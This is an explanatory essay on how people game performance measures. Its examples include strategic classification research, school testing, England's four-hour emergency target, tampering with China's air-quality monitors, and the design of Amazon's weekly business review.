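Unlike the repair-shop owner, designers often don't know which activity is useful. In an example of Manheim's, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions each pupil asks. Pupils then ask questions to earn marks, including some that waste the class's time. The teacher had seen a real pattern but had not checked whether asking questions caused the learning or resulted from it.

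Computer scientists face the same problem with classifiers, the automated rules that lenders and employers use to sort applicants. *Strategic Classification* (2015) modelled applicants who change their features to get a better result, and looked for rules that stay accurate despite those changes. It treated the changes as gaming, but an applicant who pays off a debt to improve a credit score may also have become a safer borrower. If a lender makes the score immune to such efforts, applicants have less reason to make them.

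Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by cause and effect. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and modify. Applicants respond by contributing more. The rule improves applicants if contributing makes them better programmers. But if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without changing their skill. Formally, improvement is the average skill after people respond to the rule, minus the average skill before. The rule encourages improvement if this difference is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

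The same company data could fit either explanation, since skill and contributions go together in both. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. A designer therefore can't avoid the causal question by collecting more records of the same kind. Common sense is a poor guide to causes. Rewarding employees for punctuality seems likely to raise productivity, but Miller and colleagues cite evidence that it may not.

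Using only measures that are themselves causes of the goal would be too strict, though. An exam can make pupils study if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark, even though the mark itself doesn't cause knowledge. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature still produces improvement, because people find it easier to change that feature together with a real cause than to change it alone.

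*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows how combining two measures can encourage honest work even if each is easy to game. For example, a teacher might grade pupils on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of looking up homework answers online adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If only one score counts, cheating on it earns more points than studying. If each counts for half of the final grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to that grade and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5.

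Whether such weights exist depends on how quickly a pupil can get the same scores without studying. To match what an hour of study does for both scores, the pupil needs 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 of copying homework, 80 minutes in all, so studying is the better use of time. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the pupil would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 in all. Then no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile, and the teacher would have to make cheating harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule that never penalises a higher score can induce the effort the teacher wants, some weighted sum of the scores can too, so a more complicated formula wouldn't help.

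The second measure helps because honest work raises both scores while each trick raises only one. It wouldn't help against a stolen answer sheet that covered both the test and the homework. The result also assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each score and that pupils work out their best response. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to people who don't fully understand the rule or the causes behind it. A pupil who doesn't realise that studying raises both scores may cheat even under well-chosen weights.

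### Cliffs, added measures and rehearsals

Some gaming comes from how the reward is tied to the measure, and would occur even if the measure were perfect. Suppose a salesman earns $1,000 for reaching 100 sales in a month and nothing for fewer. If he has 99 on the last day, one more sale earns him $1,000, so he may press a customer to buy early. Once he has 100, another sale that month earns him nothing, so he will hold it back for the next. If he has only 60 with two days left, the bonus gives him no reason to keep selling. A payment of $10 per sale costs the employer the same at 100 sales and gives the salesman the same reason to sell every day.

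Gibbons cites studies of sales quotas, bonus plans with floors and ceilings, and mutual funds that fit this pattern. Investors move money into the best-performing funds faster than they withdraw it from poor ones, which led some supposedly conservative fund managers to take more risk. Removing a cliff is often easy, but it prevents only the gaming that the cliff caused. A mechanic who earns the same share of every repair bill still gains from each needless repair. Some decisions also need a cutoff, such as whether a student receives a diploma.

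Employers often pair a measure with a second one that would reveal damage caused by pursuing the first. A factory that pays by the piece can also check quality, and a company that rewards sales can watch repeat purchases and customer satisfaction, which overzealous selling will eventually lower. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), which examined bonus contracts for managers at car dealerships, found that firms seem to attach the main bonus to the best measure they have and use others to correct how managers divide their effort.

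Each new measure brings its own loopholes, however, and combining measures into one score can hide how each group is doing. Suppose 80 percent of the pupils in one district come from well-off families and average 80 on a test, while the other 20 percent average 60. The district's average is 76. In a second district the proportions are reversed and both groups do better, averaging 84 and 64, but the overall average is only 68. A ministry that rewarded the overall figure would pay the district where both groups did worse, and would give every district a reason to attract richer families instead of teaching better. Publishing the two groups' averages separately avoids this, but makes the result less simple.

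Before launching a measure, a designer can ask people to try to beat it. Manheim's pre-gaming exercise is related to the pre-mortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. The participants look for activities that raise the measure a lot but add little or nothing to the real goal (in Baker's terms, a large g and little or no f). The people who do the work are well placed to find these activities; Heinz's managers, for example, could have explained how to raise this year's earnings without selling more food.

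Manheim cautions that organisations often run such exercises badly. Even a good one covers only the tricks that people think of in advance, so he also recommends fixed dates for reviewing how people have responded. Acting on the findings is harder, because a rule against each trick can also restrict honest workers, as when a school pays teachers for classroom hours and then has to prescribe their preparation time. If there are many tricks, weakening the reward may do less damage than adding a rule for each one.

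### Teaching to the test

School testing shows how much the design of a measure contributes to gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven ways in which teachers prepare pupils for a high-stakes test: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of such tests hope for the first three and plainly don't want cheating. Reallocation means moving time towards the material that the test covers, alignment means matching lessons to the test's content, and coaching means practising the test's particular format and recurring patterns.

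In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies argues that designers should target the thing they care about, even if something else is easier to measure. He says complaints about "teaching to the test" get the problem backwards, because the fault lies in failing to test for the outcomes people want. He thinks Goodhart's original problem came from targeting something believed to be related to the goal instead of the goal itself. A thermostat targets the temperature itself, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections was the right figure for a campaign to end smallpox. Central banks largely gave up on the money supply and now target inflation directly. Davies accepts that people can still game a well-chosen target.

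He is right about much of reallocation and alignment. If a writing test requires pupils to write several good essays, a teacher who spends the year preparing them for it is teaching them to write. If a school tests only grammar and essays disappear from lessons, the school is at fault. In Baker's model, a better test turns g towards f, so the designer can safely attach a larger reward to the test.

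His argument is weaker against coaching and cheating. Any exam samples a few questions, say forty, from the thousands the examiner might have asked, and a pupil can learn those forty. The contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to particular questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to statewide tests of basic skills. A broader test would not have stopped either of them, but new questions each year and secure papers might have.

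Affordable tests also can't capture some outcomes, such as curiosity, and the best evidence of curiosity may appear years after the pupil has left. For such outcomes, Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer seems better than Davies's. They would pay less for the test score, or keep the bonus away from the teachers responsible for what the test leaves out.

### England's four-hour limit

England's best-known hospital target relied on a single number, a sharp cutoff and heavy penalties, so it should have failed badly. The government announced it in 2000, and by the end of 2004 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours of arriving at an accident and emergency (A&E) department. In November 2010 the government lowered the requirement to 95 percent.

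Hospitals had strong reasons to comply. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95 percent level in a given week owed about $300 for every patient over the limit, more than twice the $140 it received for treating an average patient. Managers who kept missing the target risked their jobs. Hospitals installed computer systems that tracked each wait and alerted doctors as the limit approached, and many employed someone to monitor waiting times.

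In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how English hospitals had gamed waiting-time targets by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations for the period in which officials measured performance. They also reported that patients had waited in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of dealing with them in time. The clock started only when patients came through the door, and officials might well have found this loophole by rehearsing the target. An ambulance in the queue couldn't answer another call, so the harm could fall on someone who never appeared in the hospital's figures.

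Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. A very large number of patients left just before the four-hour mark. Falsified times explain little of this, so most of these patients really had left the department by then. Accurately recorded waiting times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and deviations from that pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 percent of records.

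The researchers used the same bunching method as the Regents study to estimate what would have happened without the threshold. Patients whose waits fell in the affected range, from three hours to six hours and forty minutes, left 21 minutes sooner on average. Those whose waits the target cut from above four hours to below it left 59 minutes sooner.

Some of this speed came from distorting medical decisions. The target made hospitals 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 percent, more likely to admit an affected patient. The extra admissions brought no detectable increase in procedures or days in hospital, so many of them seem to have served only to stop the four-hour clock. Hospitals still billed the government for them, and the cost of inpatient care rose by about 5 percent. Doctors also ordered more tests, apparently to reach a decision sooner, and shifted their attention from newly arrived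 patients to those about to pass four hours.

Yet deaths within 30 days among affected patients fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. The reduction was still about 3 percent after a year. If the benefit lasted only that year and led to no later costs, each additional year of life cost the government about $43,000, slightly above the upper end of what Britain's health service usually considers good value. Gruber and colleagues published the study in 2023 with the same 14 percent result.

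Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, probably explain the lives saved. Among patients with the most serious diagnoses, the target cut waits more than it did for others without raising admissions more, and deaths fell the most. When wards were crowded, the target still shortened waits but led to fewer extra admissions, and deaths fell by about the same amount. These comparisons between groups don't prove the cause, as the researchers' summary for VoxEU notes. But a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, also linked longer waits to deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arriving.

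The 14 percent figure rests on assumptions, because England has no systematic waiting-time data from before the target and no hospitals that were exempt from it. The estimate is valid only if the patients whom doctors hurried were similar to those who stayed past four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low if it mattered. The study also holds staffing and computer systems fixed, so it measures the effect of the four-hour incentive but not of all the changes hospitals made to prepare for it. It also could not measure harm to people waiting for an ambulance that was stuck outside a hospital.

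Even so, the result shows why a target shouldn't be judged by its gaming alone. Long waits are dangerous, so most ways of shortening them did patients some good, even though the bunching and the placeholder admissions were real. A reviewer who had seen only the gaming would have recommended scrapping the limit. The measure was crude but still fairly well aligned with the goal. The researchers could see this only because they had death records, which were not part of the target.

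The limit still applies, though hospitals no longer come close to meeting it. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) confirms that 95 percent remains the standard in the NHS Constitution, while NHS England has set lower interim targets since 2023. Hospitals last reached 95 percent in 2015, according to Patient Safety Learning, and managed 75 percent in the month before NHS England published its new three-year plan in October 2025. The plan sets a target of 82 percent for 2026/27. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *NHSE’s three-year healthcare plan ‘offers no meaningful roadmap’ to tackle long waits* (2025) says the plan's wider aim is at least 85 percent and criticises the plan for not explaining how hospitals are to reach that level.

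NHS England had wanted to replace the four-hour limit with a set of several measures. Ministers effectively dropped that idea, according to HSJ's *Ministers ditch NHS England’s A&E target review*, and chose to hold hospitals to the four-hour standard and a count of waits over 12 hours. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the hospital can't improve its four-hour figure by treating them sooner. The 12-hour count gives it a reason to keep that patient's wait under 12 hours, but also creates a second threshold after which the incentive disappears again.

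## How gaming moved when China automated its air monitors

When a designer blocks one way of gaming a measure, some of the gaming may move elsewhere. China's air-quality readings are a good test of this because the central government blocked two ways of gaming them, one after the other, while satellites measured the haze independently.

City leaders in China win promotion partly by meeting targets set by their superiors, which have included environmental targets since 2005. Economic growth also helps them win promotion, but the factories that contribute to it often pollute. Before 2013, each city's environmental bureau collected its own readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours and days, or report a lower number. In 2008, the US Embassy in Beijing began tweeting its own hourly readings. These were typically higher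 than the official figures, which people then began to doubt.

### Sending readings straight to the central government

The government responded by connecting the stations to a national network that publishes their readings every hour. It gave 74 major cities until 1 January 2013 to join and another 116 until 1 January 2014, and the remaining cities built new stations later in 2014. The instruments for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, but their readings now reached the central government in real time, and the system raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. A station also needed 20 hours of data for a valid daily figure, up from 12, which made it harder to drop bad hours. Officials elsewhere can benefit from gaps in the record too. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors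 and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious shutdowns.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used the switch to estimate how much pollution Chinese bureaus had been hiding. It compared readings before and after the date on which each of 123 cities automated its stations, 654 in all. The method, called a regression discontinuity design, fits one trend to the days before the switch and another to the days after, then measures the gap between the two trends on the day itself. Weather and factory output can change pollution over several weeks, but there is no reason for either to jump on the day a city changes its reporting system.

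After automation, reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). Satellites showed no such jump in aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight the haze blocks, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The average after automation was 99.5 µg/m³, which means bureaus had apparently been hiding about a third of the pollution. The researchers' figure of 35 percent is a share of this later average, so the increase over what cities had been reporting was larger.

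Some cities automated before their deadline and could have disguised the jump by doing so in a season when pollution was falling. In the 84 cities that automated on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 µg/m³.

Only some cities had been cheating. The researchers could make separate estimates for 74 cities with reasonably complete data, and 33 had a statistically clear increase in reported PM10 after automation. The estimated increase exceeded 75 µg/m³ in 12 cities. At one station in Zhuzhou, reported PM10 had averaged about 11 µg/m³ before automation, with little variation, and was several times higher afterwards. At a station in Beijing, the readings hardly changed. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air.

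The gaming also followed the incentives. More than 90 percent of the time, PM10 determined the index that the central government used to judge cities. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which mattered much less, rose by only 6 percent at the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

PM10 readings were still higher 7 to 12 months later, and in the published version Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) call the increase "immediate and lasting". Residents probably benefited too, since online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent, though the government was also publicising air pollution more then.

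### Cleaning the air around the monitor

The central government judged a city by the average of its station readings. After automation, a bureau could no longer alter those readings directly, but it could still change the air around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, looked for this in satellite estimates of PM2.5, the finer particles that most influence air-quality policy. Before automation, pollution followed similar trends near the monitors and farther away. Afterwards, it was 3.2 percent lower within 3 kilometres of a monitor than in unmonitored areas.

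*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), the team's summary for policymakers, identifies 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, such as limits on coal, dust and traffic. Heat-detecting satellites showed that industrial activity became 10.1 percent less likely near monitors, compared with unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, as one would expect if cities were spraying water there. Across whole cities, automation had only a small effect on pollution, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

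Cities that had falsified their data before automation later had the largest gaps in air quality between monitored and unmonitored areas. This is the best evidence that gaming moved from falsifying data to favoring monitored areas. The gap was also larger where city leaders had better prospects of promotion.

The targets may have increased the pressure to cheat. Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, explain that the central government told each province to cut particle pollution by a set percentage from its 2012 level. Suppose a city's true PM10 level in 2012 was 100 but its bureau reported 65. If officials used the reported figure as the baseline, a 10 percent cut would require a reading of 58.5. With accurate monitors, the city would have to cut real pollution by more than 41 percent to reach that reading. The cities that had cheated most would therefore have had the most reason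 to cheat again.

Local clean-up was only partly gaming, because closing a boiler beside a monitor gives the people who live there cleaner air. But the monitors stand mostly in richer, urban districts, and their readings became a worse guide to the air in the rest of the city. The model of effort spread over several activities predicts this shift of effort towards whatever the designer can see.

Adding monitors can counter the gaming. Axbard and Deng studied 177 smaller cities that received their first monitors, 552 in total, in 2015. Factories within 10 kilometres of a monitor became about 60 percent more likely to be penalised for air pollution. Each additional monitor also cut pollution across the city by about 3 percent, as measured by satellite. The central government had set the number of monitors by population and urban area, which let the researchers separate the effect of the monitors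 from other differences between cities.

This finding and the negligible city-wide effect that Yang and colleagues found can both be right, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of automating monitors in cities across China, while Axbard and Deng compared smaller cities that received more or fewer monitors. When a city has six monitors instead of one, many more factories are near a monitor, and it is harder to clean up only near the monitors.

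Some officials interfered with the monitors themselves. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the samplers, took it out when the readings looked too low, and put it back when pollution rose. Caixin's *What Bad Air?* (2018) reports that seven officials and environmental workers were sentenced to more than a year in prison in June 2017. In September and October 2017, trucks with mist cannons washed the air around monitoring stations in the cities of Xinyu and Xinyang. *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* (Zheng, 2018) reports that the authorities punished both cities' environmental chiefs, who had to criticise themselves in public, and that the truck drivers lost their jobs. Since the start of 2017, Chinese courts have been able to treat falsifying monitoring data as a crime.

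The cotton falsified the data. Spraying is harder to classify because it does clean some air, but so little that almost nobody benefits. An expert whom Caixin interviewed doubted that a crackdown would end such tricks unless the government changed how it assessed officials.

### Outsourcing the stations

City bureaus still ran the automated stations, so their staff could easily reach the sensors. In October 2015, after several cases of tampering, the environment ministry invited private firms to take over nearly 1,500 stations. It chose six firms and gave each of them two groups of cities spread over several provinces, so that no firm would become too close to the officials in one region. The ministry paid the operating costs itself. Like the Gujarat audit reform, this stopped the measured party from choosing and paying its own inspector. The firms took over during 2016. (The Xinyu and Xinyang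 cases came later, so outsourcing did not end the spraying.)

The ministry let the firms do other business with the cities. All six sold monitoring equipment or services, and city and county bureaus needed both for local stations outside the national network. A bureau could therefore offer its operator a contract formally unrelated to the national readings.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined 431 contracts between local bureaus and the six firms. Before the reform, a city and a firm had a 12.5 percent chance of signing a contract in a given quarter. After it, that probability rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the city's assigned operator than for the other firms. These figures don't represent all cities, because the sample includes only pairs that signed at least one contract between 2015 and 2018. About 13 percent of cities signed with their assigned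 operator.

Once a city had signed, its stations reported 3.3 to 5 percent less pollution, while satellite readings for the surrounding 10 kilometres showed no significant change. Fisman and colleagues think operators were returning a favour, perhaps by ignoring interference at the stations. They also found that local bureaus penalised factories within 15 kilometres of a station less, relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Most of this difference came from extra penalties for the distant factories, which tended to be smaller and less polluting.

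The contracts increased sharply when the reform began, rather than gradually as bureaus and firms got to know each other. The increase was concentrated in cities whose party secretary, the most powerful local official, was 57 or younger at the National People's Congress in March 2018 and could still expect promotion. There was no such effect where the secretary was 58 or older. A bureau could have innocent reasons to hire the same firm, which already has staff in the city and may be cheaper or easier to manage, but those reasons would not explain why the secretary's age mattered.

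The evidence that the readings were false is weaker. Lin Yang, who led the study of clean-up near monitors, raises the main objection in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026). If a city moves polluting work from beside a monitor to a site a few kilometres away, the station will correctly record cleaner air, but a satellite reading averaged over 10 kilometres may not change. A circle with a 3-kilometre radius covers only 9 percent of one with a 10-kilometre radius. If pollution fell by 5 percent in the inner circle and rose by 0.5 percent in the rest, the average would stay almost the same. The data would then look as they do in the study, even if nobody had falsified anything. At the same conference, Fisman and colleagues presented another check with satellite data averaged over 5 kilometres, but even that area includes some of the places that polluters might move to.

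Operators colluded with officials in at least one city. Yang recounts that in Linfen in 2018, people blocked the monitors' inlets, sprayed the sensors, pointed electric fans at them and switched equipment off at night, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and the operator's staff. The environmental bureau's former director went to prison for two years, and the operator lost its licence.

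Outsourcing may still have been an improvement. Yang points out that a bureau could once tamper with a station for free, but after outsourcing it had to spend money on a contract and rely on a firm that could lose its business with the ministry. Axbard and Deng found that station readings matched satellite data more closely once private firms were in charge, though they are cautious about attributing this to the change.

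In a later version of their paper, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed contracts. Among the more polluted cities, satellites showed PM2.5 falling by 0.56 µg/m³ less where bureaus had signed with their operator. The estimate calls for caution because the researchers divided this difference by 0.42 to 0.86 µg/m³, which is Axbard and Deng's estimate of the benefit of real-time monitoring, not of outsourcing. In the 2025 version, Fisman, Wang and Ye acknowledged that they could not isolate the reform's overall effect, because pollution was falling generally at the time.

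The ministry could forbid operators from selling to the cities they monitor. Fisman and colleagues suggest this but warn that a ban might discourage firms from bidding, since all the qualified ones depend on such sales for their income.

### How much of the improvement was real

Researchers detected much less gaming after each reform than the first reform had removed. Bureaus had hidden about a third of PM10 on average. If stations later read 5 percent too low in the 13 percent of cities that signed with their operators, the national average would be less than 1 percent too low. The local clean-up made a real 3.2 percent difference in the air. These estimates don't cover all the tampering with sensors, and nobody knows its total extent, but they suggest that only a small part of the gaming continued by other means.

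Much of the improvement in air quality after 2013 also seems to have been real. The table uses yearly averages from Greenstone and colleagues.

| Year | PM10 reported by stations (µg/m³) | Haze measured by satellite (optical depth) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85.1 | 0.56 |
| 2013 | 112.0 | 0.56 |
| 2014 | 106.4 | 0.55 |
| 2015 | 94.0 | 0.51 |
| 2016 | 87.7 | 0.46 |

From 2013 to 2016, reported PM10 fell by 22 percent and satellite haze by 18 percent. The two scales aren't interchangeable, but the similar declines make it unlikely that gaming produced most of the fall in reported PM10. Comparing only the station readings for 2012 and 2016 would suggest that the air had become slightly worse, because honest reporting had raised the readings by enough to offset four years of progress. A designer who stops the gaming of a measure therefore also needs a new baseline.

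Peng's thesis, *Selective siting or strategic cleaning* (2020), estimates that extra cleaning near monitors could account for 5 percent of the observed fall in PM2.5 between 2011 and 2017. It finds no sign that cities put monitors in unusually clean places, mainly because the central government chose most of the sites.

The later years look less encouraging. Satellite readings dropped around the time of the outsourcing reform, then stayed flat while station readings continued to fall. Reported PM2.5 fell over the year starting in November 2017, and Fisman and colleagues attribute about 19 percent of that fall to the contracts between cities and operators. Nobody has established how much of the rest was due to local clean-up, undetected tampering or satellite error.

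The satellite record was useful because no city could alter it and no official's promotion depended on it. Without it, people might have blamed the 2013 jump on a bad winter. Yang and colleagues recommend that the government use satellite data, mobile monitors and reports from the public alongside the stations when it evaluates cities.

Satellites are only a rough check, however, because they measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, while people breathe the air at ground level. Some of the most detailed satellite maps also include station readings, so false readings can carry over into them. Fisman and colleagues avoided one such dataset for this reason.

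Haze data also can't show what happens to pollutants other than particles. Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Costs of Blue Skies*, found that cities under pressure to meet PM2.5 targets neglected the emissions that form ozone. Deaths attributed to PM2.5 fell, but ozone increased, causing additional deaths and reducing the number of birds. They conservatively estimate that these harms cancelled about 24 percent of the policy's net benefits. Neglecting ozone required no tampering, since the cities were working on the pollutant they had been told to reduce.

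## Giving people control of the inputs that drive the result

China's reforms made it harder for city bureaus to report false readings, but they didn't help cities clean their air. The factory foreman is in the same position if he can no longer fake his 10,000 units but still doesn't know how to make them.

In the quality-control tradition of Deming and Wheeler, managers address this by looking for *controllable inputs*, quantities that people can change directly and that seem to cause the result. They ask people to work on those inputs rather than on the *output measure*, the final result that nobody can set directly. In the factory, the output measure is the number of units made in a month. The controllable inputs might include how often the crew services the machines and how many spare parts it keeps beside the line.

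### The argument and the objections to it

The case for this remedy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People game a target when they can't reach it any other way.
2. They can reach it honestly only if they know which inputs cause the result and have the authority to change them.
3. So giving people control of the inputs, and spare time to work on them, reduces gaming.

The foreman had no alternative to gaming, but some people game a measure even when they do have one. Heinz's managers could have tried to sell more food, but changing the date on a shipment was easier. Wheeler, whom Commoncog quotes, thinks distortion is always easier than improvement. If he is right, people who can improve the work will still be tempted to game the measure. The mechanic in Baker's model fixes real faults and also sells needless repairs, because both add to the bills. But people who can't improve the work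 can respond to pressure only by gaming or failing, so extra pressure on them achieves nothing useful.

People can sometimes reach a target without knowing what causes the result, through luck or a skill they can't put into words. But most business results are harder to control than body weight, where everyone knows that the inputs are food and exercise. The people who have the target often lack authority over the cause. In Amazon's early days, changing the price of one product meant rebuilding the website's whole catalogue, which took a day, so managers couldn't experiment with prices. The company's leaders wanted to replace the system, but nothing happened for weeks. They eventually realized that they needed to recruit more software engineers, because the existing ones were all busy keeping the site running. Giving the managers who set prices a tougher target would not have solved that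 shortage.

Even if both premises are true, control may not reduce gaming, because people can use their freedom badly. An official who can choose a supplier without approval can give the contract to his cousin. Workers who find a better method may keep quiet about it if they expect managers to raise next year's target. The conclusion therefore also depends on people gaining from honest improvement, or at least not losing by it.

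### What a process can deliver

Wheeler calls a target the "voice of the customer" because it expresses what customers or managers want from a process. The "voice of the process" is how the process actually behaves and what it can deliver.

Wheeler uses a process behaviour chart to find out what a process can deliver. Walter Shewhart, a statistician and Deming's mentor, invented the chart while working on telephone manufacturing at Bell Labs. Commoncog's *Becoming Data Driven, From First Principles* explains that almost every business figure goes up and down for no particular reason, and that the chart estimates how large these routine movements are.

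Suppose a workshop makes 100, 104, 98, 102, 96 and 100 chairs in six successive weeks. The mean is 100. The changes from one week to the next, ignoring their direction, are 4, 6, 4, 6 and 4, so the average change (the *average moving range*) is 4.8. The limits of routine variation are then:

100 ± 2.66 × 4.8 = 100 ± 12.8, or about 87 to 113

Multiplying the average change by 2.66 gives three standard deviations. If the weekly figures follow a bell curve, consecutive figures differ by an average of 1.128 standard deviations, and 3 divided by 1.128 is 2.66. The method also works fairly well for most other distributions, and Chin puts its false alarm rate at about 3 percent. Limits based on six weeks are rough, and the workshop should recalculate them as it collects more data.

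If the process stays the same, nearly every week should fall between 87 and 113 chairs. A manager who sets a target of 115 is asking for more than that process can produce. The joiners might reach the target once by working through a weekend, but output would then drop. To make 115 chairs regularly, the workshop has to change the process, perhaps by buying a second saw or simplifying the design.

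A target of 103 is inside the limits, so the workshop will sometimes miss it by chance, as the factory did with its quota. If the manager demands an explanation for every miss, people will make one up.

The chart also shows when an explanation is worth looking for. Wheeler uses three signals:

- one point outside the limits;
- three out of four consecutive points closer to a limit than to the mean;
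- eight consecutive points on the same side of the mean.

An unexpected jump in output can reveal an input nobody had thought of. If the workshop repeats the suspected cause and output rises again, it has probably found an input it can control.

Wheeler insists on calculating the limits from the moving range rather than from the ordinary standard deviation of all the data. Suppose the workshop buys the saw and makes exactly 20 more chairs in each of the next six weeks than in the first six. The mean across all 12 weeks is 110. With the ordinary standard deviation, the improvement counts as routine variation, so the limits are 110 ± 32 and there is no signal. The moving range includes the improvement as a single large step, so the limits are 110 ± 16, and the rule about three points out of four detects the change.

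A chart can make some false data look suspicious, though it can't correct it. The foreman who reported exactly 10,000 units every month would have an average moving range of zero, and no real production line is that steady. The air monitor in Zhuzhou also showed very little variation before it was automated.

### Amazon's weekly business review

Amazon's weekly business review is the best-known attempt to run a whole company this way. It began after the holiday season of 2000, when orders nearly overwhelmed the company and office staff had to work in the warehouses. Commoncog's *The Amazon Weekly Business Review (WBR)* describes how executives meet every Wednesday to review 400 to 500 measures in an hour, or 90 minutes in the holiday season.

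Each measure has an owner. If the measure has moved only as much as usual, the owner says "nothing to see here", everyone looks at the graph for a second, and the meeting moves on. The owner has to explain an unusual movement, or a target missed for several weeks, but may say that the cause is still unknown, which removes one reason to invent explanations. The review doesn't use process behaviour charts. Colin Bryar, a former Amazon executive, thinks people who look at the same graphs every week learn to recognise routine variation by eye.

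The review includes output measures such as revenue, but the executives spend most of the discussion on controllable inputs. Most of the goals that Amazon's senior leaders choose each year are also inputs, and can be as specific as adding 500 musical instruments to the French website. The leaders expect teams to fully achieve about three quarters of these goals.

Choosing the right input took Amazon several attempts. When it expanded beyond books, it wanted to offer a better selection. It assumed that more product pages meant more choice, so it counted the new pages that its retail teams created. The teams responded by adding hundreds and even thousands of products, but sales didn't rise. Few people wanted some of the new products, which filled warehouse space that popular products needed. Over many weekly meetings, the executives changed the measure three times.

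| Input measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Number of product pages | Teams get credit for products nobody looks at |
| Number of times customers view the pages | Teams get credit even if the product is out of stock |
| Share of views where the product is in stock | Teams get credit even if delivery is slow |
| Share of views where the product is in stock and ready for two-day shipping | Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, worried that it was too narrow |

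Amazon kept the last version, which it called Fast Track In Stock. Jeff Wilke, another executive, had argued that it would lead to improvements across the retail business, and Bryar and his co-author Bill Carr say it did.

The count of product pages stopped being a useful measure once it became a target, as Goodhart's law predicts. Amazon noticed this because its review shows each input together with the output it is supposed to affect. Executives can see when teams keep raising an input without improving the output, and they then change the input or drop it. They can also see damage elsewhere, such as the rising cost of storing unwanted stock.

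The finance department runs the meeting and certifies the numbers. Its staff correct misleading statements, follow up unanswered questions and can investigate any measure. Finance and the owners of important measures are also expected to check them by a second method, much as engineers repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. Customer complaints are another check. One customer wrote that repeated $1 authorisations by Amazon had used up her credit limit, and her card was declined when she tried to buy medicine for her child. The fault looked rare, but the investigation found that it had caused problems elsewhere.

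All of this comes from people with a stake in the method. Bryar and Carr described the review in their book *Working Backwards* and now run a consultancy that helps companies adopt it. Chin learned it from Bryar while helping him explain it to clients in 2022. They don't compare Amazon with a similar company that lacked such a review, or measure how much gaming the review prevented. But they do report failures, such as in one large software group where the meetings filled up with too many people and measures. Participants attacked whoever had a bad number, and some speakers seemed to drag out discussions so that the meeting would end before their own area came up.

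Bryar told Chin that Amazon didn't punish the teams that had pursued the wrong input, but Chin doesn't know what happened to their performance ratings. If a team loses its bonus when executives correct a measure, it has a reason to hide evidence that the measure is wrong. Chin suspects that Amazon's long-term stock grants reduce this problem, because employees gain when the whole company does well.

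### Ranking employees by AI use

In 2026, Amazon and other technology companies began using an input measure without such a check: the number of tokens their employees used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes, each about three quarters of a word. Employees soon called using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing".

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). The workers used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals, according to an April 2026 article in Fortune. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million.

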